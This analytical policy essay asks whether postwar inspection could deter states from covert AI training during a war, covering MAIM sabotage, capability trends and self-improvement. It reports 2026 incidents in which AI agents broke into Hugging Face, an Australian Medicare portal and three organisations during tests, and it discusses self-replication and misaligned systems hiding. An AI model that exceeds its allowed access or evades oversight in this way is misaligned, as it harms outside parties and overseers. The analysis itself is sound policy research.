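Researchers can at least test hacking. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a test of their cyber skills. According to *Red Kraken*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, the models found a way onto the internet and combined stolen credentials with previously unknown vulnerabilities to meet the test's original objective. The break-in depended on their willingness to attack an outside target as well as on their skill, so it is an imperfect measure of either.

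*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with humans in offensive cyber operations. It concluded that the agents had become too capable for the simpler tests used before, and called for tests against defenders who fight back, which are harder and more expensive to build. The lack of such defenders matters a great deal for estimating *a*, because in a war the people running a network can disconnect it, repair it and use AI of their own. These tests also measure what a model can do in total, not how much more a forbidden model could do than the best permitted one, which is what a leader deciding whether to break the cap needs to know.

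Military exercises come closer to real wars, but they don't show how much AI changes the odds of winning either. In July 2026, American lawmakers took part in a war game about Taiwan in which attackers used AI to interfere with logistics and routing systems, spread misinformation and trick another AI system into following malicious instructions, according to Defense One (2026). Since American forces would have to cross the Pacific, delays caused by such attacks could affect who ends up holding the island. But the players were deciding which networks to defend first and whether moving forces would deter China or escalate the crisis, and did not estimate how much AI had changed the odds.

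RAND has run a series of exercises called "Day After AGI", about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that participants face a sudden crisis and work out a response with a simulated National Security Advisor. Girven, who writes for the same project, mentions a scenario called "Cyber Surprise". The exercises study how a government would react to an AI breakthrough and leave open whether the breakthrough would win a war.

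The most useful support for a large effect may come from the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that AGI will transform the military balance between nuclear powers. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he accepts that if one side alone could find every enemy intrusion in its own networks while disabling the enemy's communications and targeting, its conventional forces would gain a large advantage, at least briefly. He says he does not know whether this is realistic.

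### From a trained model to a fielded force

Turning a finished model into a military capability would still take time. Fearon gives the example of an AI system with a brilliant design for drone swarms. People would still have to build the factories, settle the production process and work out how units should use the drones, and they would disagree about much of it. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same collection, assumes that integrating AGI widely into major armed forces would take more than a few years. Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, similarly notes that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread through the economies that used them.

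These delays apply mainly to equipment and organisation. A model that is good at hacking could be used soon after training, with a small staff and no new factory. A covert training run meant to help blind the enemy's forces could therefore matter even in a fairly short war, but one meant to help design a better aircraft would probably come too late.

Chips and electricity are another constraint. A forbidden training run diverts both from other war work, and running the finished model requires more of them. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves expect a state's power to depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. A belligerent that trains an excellent model and then loses half its data centres to bombing could run far fewer copies of it.

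A technical lead may also be brief. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that models anyone can download were about four months behind the best closed ones. If an enemy could catch up that quickly, the side with a covert system would have only a few months to win the war or force the enemy into irreversible mistakes. That can be long enough, as when Germany defeated France in about six weeks in 1940.

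Epoch's figure is also a poor guide to a war under an AI cap. Developers currently stay close together because they are all racing, and those behind can learn from published research and the leaders' products. A state that obeyed the cap would have stopped racing, so its enemy's lead could last longer. That lead would end only when the compliant state discovered the forbidden system and either stole it or broke the cap too.

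Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, doubts that being first in AI necessarily brings the most benefit. He treats AI competition as both a sprint and a marathon, in which accidents, misuse and disruption offset the gains. RAND, which published the paper, says even modest advantages in resilience could let a country that loses the sprint pull ahead later. This is more reassuring over a decade than during a war, because a country that loses its capital early in the war may not get the chance to catch up.

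A rough calculation shows how these obstacles combine. Suppose a fully working system would raise the chance of winning an evenly balanced war from 50 to 100 per cent. If there is a 60 per cent chance of building the system, a 50 per cent chance of using it before the war ends and a 70 per cent chance that the enemy has no answer to it, the expected gain is 50 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 10 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but they show that a system that would be decisive if everything went well could still offer only a modest expected gain when the leader has to decide whether to build it.

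### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build the first atomic bombs is the obvious example of a secret wartime programme that succeeded. The US Army took charge of it in 1942, and at its height it employed roughly 130,000 people. Harry Truman got his first full briefing on it thirteen days after becoming president in April 1945. Germany surrendered on 8 May, and the first test took place in New Mexico on 16 July. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August, and Japan announced its surrender on the 15th of that month.

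Germany and Japan never inspected the Manhattan Project, because both were under occupation and in no position to ask. The American government published its own technical history, the Smyth Report, within days of the atomic bombings and decided what to leave out. A victorious state that had broken an AI cap could also publish a selective account, and might present it as a substitute for inspection.

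The Manhattan Project broke no agreement, since no treaty limited nuclear research. American leaders had no violation to hide and no reason to fear inspectors, so the case can't show whether the prospect of inspection would have restrained them. It shows only that a winner can keep the losers out of its laboratories, and that a large project can stay hidden from the enemy for years. It was not hidden from the Soviet Union, then an American ally, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs was passing it details of the bomb.

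The project also shows how hard it is to estimate *a*. It began out of fear of a German bomb and finished after Germany's defeat. By then Japan had lost most of its navy and was under blockade. Historians still disagree about whether the bombs or the Soviet declaration of war did more to bring about its surrender. The bomb may have changed when the war ended and how many people died, but it can't have added much to the chance of an Allied victory, which was already close to certain. Nobody could have known that in 1942. The leaders who approved the project had to base their decision on what the bomb might do in a war they could still lose.

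The United States then had the only atomic bombs for four years, although few of them at first. This monopoly did not give it enough of an advantage to dictate terms to a rival as large and determined as the Soviet Union, which blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and tested its own bomb in August 1949. The monopoly still strengthened the American position after the war. A leader might likewise start a covert AI project expecting it to be useful in peacetime, even if it came too late for the fighting. The model of the leader's choice does not include this motive.

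### What nuclear weapons leave to be won

Nuclear weapons have since limited what a secret weapon can achieve against a country that has them. Fearon points out that a country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. War between nuclear powers depends less on military strength than conventional war between great powers did. It resembles an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation, and the side that cares more about the outcome may outbid the side with the better army. North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States, yet Fearon thinks its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion.

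AI could cancel this protection only by making possible either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against any that survived. Fearon expects neither. A first strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right together, and nobody could rehearse it. The targeted country could add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks, or hide missile submarines in large lakes. If the attacker's missile defences became too good, the targeted country could smuggle bombs into the attacker's territory. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by IAPS, an AI policy research institute, likewise predicts that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence.

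Many of these answers depend on some warning. A state that does not know about its enemy's new system has no reason to move its submarines or add decoys, so a covert project could face defences designed for an older threat. Fearon acknowledges that AGI could improve the odds of a first strike if the target did not change its forces. But his argument about testing would still hold, because the attacker could never be confident that the strike would work, and it could lose several cities if it were slightly wrong.

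Nuclear retaliation makes total victory over a nuclear power unlikely, which partly answers the objection that a side that cheats and wins will escape inspection. If neither side can occupy the other, the war probably ends in a settlement. The losing side would still have a government and an arsenal, and could ask for inspection as part of the terms. Its bargaining power would be limited, though, because it could hardly threaten nuclear war over access to computer logs unless it believed that the winner's AI would soon endanger its deterrent.

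A leader may also be fighting for much less than total victory. Fearon's example of where AI could help is a Chinese attempt to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A system that disabled them for a few weeks might decide who controlled the island without threatening anybody's nuclear weapons, so *a* could be large for a limited aim even if it was close to zero for conquering the United States. But the leader would value this prize less than national survival, so inspection could deter covert development with a smaller penalty.

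Keay and Peters (2026) report in *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* that, according to an exercise called Azure Dragon, an intense conventional war over Taiwan could lead to limited nuclear war. They wrote the paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation and use the finding to argue for stronger American nuclear forces in the region. An AI system that brought one side close to defeat would increase the risk of nuclear war, because that side might escalate.

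### Sabotage before the project succeeds

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states deter each other from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any such project before it finishes. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Because large data centres are hard to protect, they think MAIM already describes the current situation. They estimate that burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building it normally and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

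They describe escalating measures, from spying to open war. The right-hand column of the table adds each measure's probable effect on a later inspection.

| Step | Examples | Likely effect on a later inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking staff devices | Could supply evidence, though from an interested party |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, secretly degrading training | Tampered runs may not match their records when inspectors rerun them |
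| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, disrupting power plants | Removes part of the record |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or power stations | Destroys chips and any logs stored with them |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening other assets | Destroys more evidence and makes a settlement harder |

Unlike postwar inspection, sabotage could stop a cheater before it benefits, even one that would otherwise win the war, and it needs no access afterward. It would also make inspection more effective. If sabotage stopped half of all forbidden runs, an *a* of 40 points would fall to 20, and the penalty needed for deterrence would fall to about a sixth of what it was.

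#### Whether rivals could see the project

MAIM depends on each side knowing when the other is close to success. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that neither could know this reliably. Spies can watch chips and data centres, but much progress comes from better algorithms, which leave little to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that cost far less than its American competitors. Work may be spread across many laboratories, and a breakthrough may come faster than analysts can report it. Spying on a rival's project also looks much like stealing it, so monitoring can itself raise tension.

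According to the Modern War Institute article, American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, or they might miss a powerful new design altogether. The article contrasts this with the first Soviet nuclear test, which Western aircraft detected by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, since a new AI system would leave no similar evidence.

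Even fairly good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. If one in twenty large data centres hosted a forbidden run, and analysts flagged 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others, about seven in ten of the flagged sites would not be hosting one.

IAPS thinks that if progress towards superintelligence took months or years, China would probably have time to notice an American breakthrough and respond, unless a large algorithmic advance caught it by surprise. The projects most likely to decide a war are presumably also the largest, and their chips, power use and staff would make them the easiest to detect. A small training run in an ordinary building would be much harder to detect but would usually matter less. MAIM might therefore work against an AI equivalent of the Manhattan Project but fail against a small, clever team, and better algorithms make that kind of project more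 plausible.

#### What the threat adds once the war has started

War weakens the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, even though it makes an attack easier to justify. The threat works only if leaders believe that complying with the cap makes their country's data centres safer. If the enemy will bomb every large data centre because it supports the war effort, complying does not protect them and cheating adds little risk. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare ordinary AI services partly for this reason, but in wartime the same buildings may serve both civilians and the army.

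The threat retains more force in a limited war. During the Korean War, American leaders avoided bombing air bases in China because they feared widening the conflict. Two nuclear powers fighting over an island might similarly spare each other's main data centres, so each would have something to lose by starting a forbidden run. But a strike on those data centres would end that restraint. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection on AGI, warns that a state that thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first". AI Frontiers describes how two such states could each attack because each expected the other to.

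Secret sabotage carries less risk of escalation but deters less. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which helps saboteurs go unnoticed. A government that blames its own engineers for the failure learns nothing about the consequences of cheating and will probably try again.

Sealed logs could reduce some of these dangers. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. A government that learned its enemy was about to bomb a data centre could offer to unseal the logs for that site alone and show them to a neutral inspector. This might save a site with no covert AI project, if the inspector could work quickly and the enemy was willing to wait. Refusing would increase suspicion, though the government might only be protecting military secrets.

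MAIM also requires both sides to take AI's military potential very seriously. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists "Superintelligence leads to world domination" as the first of MAIM's four main claims. A state that doubted this claim would have little reason to risk a wider war to stop a rival's training run, but believing it would also strongly tempt a state to start its own.

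### Leaders who expect a wonder weapon

A leader considering breaking the cap acts on an estimate of *a* that may be badly wrong. Mueller argues that stability will depend more on what decision-makers believe about AGI than on how close it is or what it can do. In a RAND mathematical model of the AI race, states likewise weigh the perceived benefits of arriving first against the perceived risks.

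In the rough calculation above, the three chances were 60, 50 and 70 per cent. Enthusiastic scientists might tell the leader that each was 90 per cent, which would raise the expected gain from about 10 points to about 36 and make the penalty needed to deter the leader about ten times as large. If the scientists were wrong, the leader would have gained very little by breaking the cap, but the threat of inspection would still have failed to prevent the violation.

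Similarly, in July 1943 Adolf Hitler gave Germany's V-2 rocket top priority after its developers showed him a film of a test launch. Germany fired about 3,000 of them from September 1944 but still lost the war. Hitler was already losing when he made the decision, which gave him a motive to believe good news about a new weapon. A leader hoping that a secret AI system could reverse a defeat would have the same motive. This kind of mistake could also start a nuclear war, if a government wrongly concluded that its rival was about to disarm it.

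Arguments like Fearon's could therefore help deterrence if the leaders who control the data centres believed them. Public boasts about AI weaken deterrence. Modern War Institute advises American officials to be careful about promising AI "Wunderwaffen" (wonder weapons), because such talk could intensify nuclear competition. It could also persuade an adversary's leader that a covert project was worth the risk. Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* reports a related argument by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who used game theory to conclude that a race to superintelligence would raise the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI.

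States can also reduce the actual likelihood of a decisive advantage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who develops AGI first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends combining resilience with mutual restraint instead of threatening preventive war. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that shared dangers such as misaligned AI could also create conditions for cooperation.

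Backup communications, isolated command networks and dispersed forces would all lower *a*. In the model of the leader's choice, even a modest fall in *a* greatly reduces the penalty needed. These measures also work whether or not the inspectors ever return. Mueller's main reservation is the cost, most of which a state has to pay in advance. An attacker can also still look for whatever the state left unprotected. A government would have to show its enemy enough of these defences to discourage it, though its armed forces would usually rather keep them secret.

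## Timing evidence: whether a misaligned system would exist before inspectors arrive

Backup networks and dispersed forces protect a state against an enemy's AI, but they do less against an AI that its own builders cannot control. If a government trains a misaligned system during the war and it does irreversible harm before inspectors return, the inspectors may establish who built it and when, but too late to prevent the harm.

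According to the objection, one failure could be too many even if postwar inspection deters most governments. If each of two belligerents independently has a 90 per cent chance of complying, the chance that at least one cheats is 19 per cent. With five belligerents, it is 41 per cent. A state that fears only its enemy's decisive advantage needs just the enemy to comply, but a state that fears a misaligned system needs everyone to comply, including its allies and its own generals.

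Whether inspectors would come too late depends on how long they stay away and how quickly a covert project could produce a dangerous system.

### How long inspectors stay away

The gap in inspections lasts from the day inspectors leave until they reach the sites they need to inspect, so it includes both the war and the wait after the fighting ends. The Gulf War of 1991 lasted six weeks, and inspectors were in Iraq by May, about four months after the bombing began. Germany fought for 51 months in the First World War, and the Allied commissions started work 14 months after the armistice. The Korean War lasted three years, and the Iran-Iraq War lasted almost eight.

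Inspectors can take a long time to arrive even after a short war. Israel and Iran fought for twelve days in June 2025, but seventeen months later inspectors had not reached the bombed nuclear sites, and a second war had begun in the meantime. In Syria, it took inspectors seventeen months after Assad fell to reach several important undeclared sites, even though the new government wanted them there.

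These examples give a range rather than an average, because most come from the history of inspections, not a sample of all wars. They suggest that the access deadline proposed earlier could matter as much as the length of the fighting.

### How far AI could advance in the meantime

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, defined as the time a human expert would need. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, applies this measure to hacking tasks. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the length of the tasks models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Six months earlier, AISI had estimated the doubling time at eight months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had since exceeded both trends.

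METR, a non-profit research group, runs similar tests on software tasks, and AISI calculates a doubling time of about four months from METR's results. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also put the doubling at "roughly every four months". Because both figures rely on METR's data, their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they came from separate data. Anthropic reports that its best model in March 2024 could handle software tasks of about four minutes, and that two years later a successor managed tasks of 12 hours, 180 times as long.

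The table applies doubling times of four and eight months to gaps of different lengths.

| Gap between inspections | Length | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, January to May 1991 | 4 months | 2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Iran's bombed sites, June 2025 to November 2026 | 17 months so far | 19-fold | 4-fold |
| A hypothetical two-year gap | 24 months | 64-fold | 8-fold |
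| Germany, August 1914 to January 1920 | 65 months | about 78,000-fold | about 280-fold |

The last row shows why these figures should not be read as forecasts. Starting from 12-hour tasks, a 64-fold increase gives tasks of about 19 working weeks, which is at least imaginable, but a 78,000-fold increase gives tasks of about 450 working years.

Even the present level is hard to measure, because the longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction. Its tests also provide little evidence about how models perform against defended systems or when AI will reach any particular threshold. A system that can work alone for weeks is not necessarily misaligned. The trend is relevant to how soon a covert project could build a system powerful enough to be dangerous,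 but it doesn't show whether that system would be dangerous.

#### What war would do to the trend

The four-month figure comes from a rich industry in peacetime, with new chips arriving every month. Anthropic acknowledges that a sudden loss of computing power or electricity would slow progress, and a war between the United States and China could easily cause such a loss.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that each year the compute used for training has grown four- to fivefold, while better algorithms have roughly tripled what each unit of compute achieves. If task length depends on the two combined, and a war stops the growth in compute but not in algorithms, a rough calculation puts the doubling time at nine or ten months instead of four. Task length would then increase five- or sixfold over a two-year gap, instead of 64-fold.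 Progress might be slower still, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

On the other hand, a government at war can requisition chips. Several companies now divide the supply among themselves and use much of it to serve customers. If a state put most of its chips into one project, it could do a much larger training run than any company has, even without new chips. Whether it finished the run might then depend on enemy bombing.

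The calculation would also fail if AI systems became good enough at AI research to speed it up by themselves. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps getting faster without any growth in the number of researchers or chips. In their model it happens when

return to research effort × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

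They estimate the return to research effort at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. They estimate the effect of algorithms on capability at about 6.5, using data on existing models. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

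They estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since the company's first coding agent appeared in February 2025, so a fourfold increase works out to about 9 per cent per point, compounded. To reach 15 per cent, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

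So the loop did not appear to sustain itself in September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overstated their gains, which would mean the loop was even further from sustaining itself. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the effect was growing, and the latest models may be closer to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

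This is the most important uncertainty about timing for a wartime cap. Below the threshold, cutting off a country's chip imports should slow a covert project considerably. Above it, progress could accelerate on the chips the country already had until some other shortage stopped it. Scher and colleagues think AI systems doing AI research could produce superintelligence within months or a couple of years, which is shorter than many wars. Cunningham and colleagues add that a sudden acceleration would leave less time to put safeguards in place. A secret project would already have less scrutiny, because few outsiders could criticise its methods.

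States could allow for some of this when they choose the cap. If the level they consider dangerous is four doublings above the cap, a covert project advancing at the recent pace would need about sixteen months to reach it, and a lower cap would give more time. But the margin has to be measured from the most capable system a state has ever built, because a country that had trained a model above the cap before the agreement would already know how to do it and could return to that level in a single run.

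### How long incidents took to surface in 2026

Several AI systems broke into outside organisations in 2026 without their developers intending it. None of these incidents came close to a loss of control, but they show how long such events can go unnoticed even in peacetime, when developers have their own records and are not under attack.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI notified the government on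 10 September, 84 days after the incident.

Discovery therefore took up to 55 of those days, and disclosure took at least another 29. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays OpenAI's explanation that it had meant to finish investigating before giving a detailed account. OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

OpenAI had sent the notice to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. The Australian government had not detected the intrusion itself, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look at why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

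At Anthropic, almost all the delay was in discovering the incidents. Three of its models entered the systems of three organisations during hacking tests because a configuration error had connected a supposedly closed test environment to the internet. The earliest incident was in April. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations noticed the intrusions until Anthropic reviewed its past tests, according to NDTV's *Anthropic AI Models Hacked 3 Organisations During Cybersecurity Tests*. Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* reports that the company stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, found the incidents the next day and told the organisations on 27 July. Sinkewicz's (2026) *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* reports that it went public on 30 July.

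| Incident | Event | Developer discovered it | Developer told those affected | Delay in discovery | Delay in disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days |
| Anthropic, earliest of three | April | 24 July | 27 July | About three months | 3 days |

A Google case is harder to divide in this way because bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian report on the Medicare breach, does not say when Google discovered it. The report says only that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test in May 2026. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face break-in only after about a week, when others had already contained the threat and alerted the FBI.

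Anthropic found the incidents very quickly once it looked. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) says the company reviewed 141,006 past runs, and that it started only after OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. The same break-in prompted OpenAI to search its old records, where it found the Medicare incident. These cases are encouraging for retrospective verification because they show that searching surviving logs can uncover events that nobody noticed when they happened.

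The evidence is less encouraging about timing. At a four-month doubling time, task length grows by about 60 per cent in 84 days. Both companies could search whenever they chose, but inspectors with sealed logs would have to wait for the war to end. During the war, a government would have little reason to look for evidence of its own violation.

Typical delays are probably longer than these, because the table omits incidents that nobody has discovered. Anthropic also said it found no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. Its models were doing their assigned task, in most cases mistaking the targets for part of the exercise. A system trying to hide could take much longer to find.

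### Whether fear of the system would restrain its builder

The earlier model of the leader's choice can include fear of a misaligned system, which might restrain a leader even without inspectors. Let *r* be the leader's estimate of the chance that the forbidden run ends in a loss of control, and *L* the harm that would do, on the scale where victory is worth 100. Cheating now pays when

*aV* > *rL* + (1 − *w* − *a*)*qdkF*

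Suppose the leader regards a loss of control as ten times as bad as forgoing victory, so *L* is 1,000. If covert AI adds 10 percentage points to the chance of winning, a leader who puts *r* at 1 per cent has nothing to gain by cheating, with or without inspectors. If it adds 40 points, *r* has to be 4 per cent. The *r* needed to deter cheating rises only in proportion to the military advantage, whereas the penalty needed from inspection rose sixteenfold over the same range. A leader who cheats and wins the war may escape the inspectors but would still face the danger from the system.

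A weaker fear would also help inspection. If the leader puts *r* at 0.5 per cent, the penalty needed falls from about 40 to 20 when the advantage is 10 points, but only from about 635 to 556 when the advantage is 40 points. At an *r* of 0.1 per cent, fear makes almost no difference in either case.

The behaviour of AI developers gives reason to doubt that belief in the danger leads to restraint. Scher and colleagues cite a survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation was between 10 and 25 per cent, but his company went on building more powerful models. Elon Musk has suggested that he joined the race because it would happen without him. Scher and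 colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, in which each developer fears the result but would gain little safety by stopping alone.

The strength of this excuse depends on whether the two sides' projects would fail for the same reasons. If the risks are independent and small, a second forbidden run nearly doubles the total danger, so a leader who fears the technology should hold back even when the enemy is cheating. But if both sides use similar methods, so that either both systems would be controllable or neither would, the enemy's run already carries most of the danger. A second run then adds little risk and might prevent defeat. Wartime leaders would have a strong incentive to believe that the risks are shared, because that would justify their own run.

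Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so too, in a way that everyone could verify. That condition is reasonable in peacetime, but sealed logs cannot satisfy it during a war. The company also calls the incentive to defect quietly from a pause "enormous", because whoever continued could take the lead. Self-restraint therefore cannot fully replace inspection. It probably works best between governments that trust each other and so have little need for self-restraint or inspection.

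The Manhattan Project is a precedent for a wartime project that took a catastrophic risk seriously and continued. Its physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, calculated that it would not, and went on to test the bomb. They could rely on known physics, but according to Scher and colleagues, nobody can say with certainty how an AI system would act in situations unlike its training, so a leader who asked for a similar calculation would get competing opinions. A leader who was losing the war could choose the most reassuring opinion, and might see a disaster after the regime's destruction as little additional loss.

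### What inspectors could still shut down

A dangerous system may exist for some time before it does irreversible harm. It needs chips to run on and access to other systems, and its owner may keep it on a closed network for fear that the enemy will steal it. Anthropic argues that even very capable AI would be slowed by the physical world, where experiments and construction take time. If the harm comes some time after training, inspectors who arrive late could still find the system and switch it off.

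Suppose, for illustration, that a covert system has a 5 per cent chance each month of causing irreversible harm. If inspectors reach it a year after its completion, there is a 54 per cent chance that it has not yet done so. After two years the chance is 29 per cent. If the monthly risk is 2 per cent, the chances are 78 per cent after one year and 62 per cent after two. On these assumptions, a late inspection is still quite useful even where deterrence has failed, and getting inspectors in a year earlier makes a large difference.

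The monthly risk might rise after the war. During the war a small team would probably run the system for a few military purposes, while afterwards the government might put it to work in ministries and companies. Inspectors who arrived before this wider use began would have fewer machines to search.

The main difficulty is finding every copy of a forbidden model. Shavit points out that people can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer graphics chips, because running a model requires much less communication between chips than training it. A register of data-centre chips would not reveal those copies. He wants rules to stop the most dangerous training runs, and treats the spread of finished models as a separate problem that his design does not solve.

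Inspectors would need to find every copy. If they had a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, they would have a 59 per cent chance of finding them all if there were five, and a 12 per cent chance if there were twenty. A very large model would run slowly on consumer hardware, and a system that needed thousands of fast chips to be dangerous would be easier to contain. But anyone who kept a copy could wait for better hardware.

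Inspectors may learn from staff about copies that people made, but there might be no witnesses to copies that a system made of itself. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI has seen fast increases in models' ability to replicate themselves. This finding does not show whether models would try to do so outside a test.

Unlike the owner of a secret weapon that works, a government that discovered it had built a misaligned system would have an interest in containing it, and might need outside help to find the copies. The agreement could encourage such a government to come forward by reducing the penalty for those that report early. The Medicare case suggests asking for a short preliminary warning within days, instead of a finished account, and having it sent to an office staffed around the clock. But if a warning sent during the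 war leaked, the enemy would learn that the government had both broken the cap and lost control of the system, and few governments would take that risk before a ceasefire.
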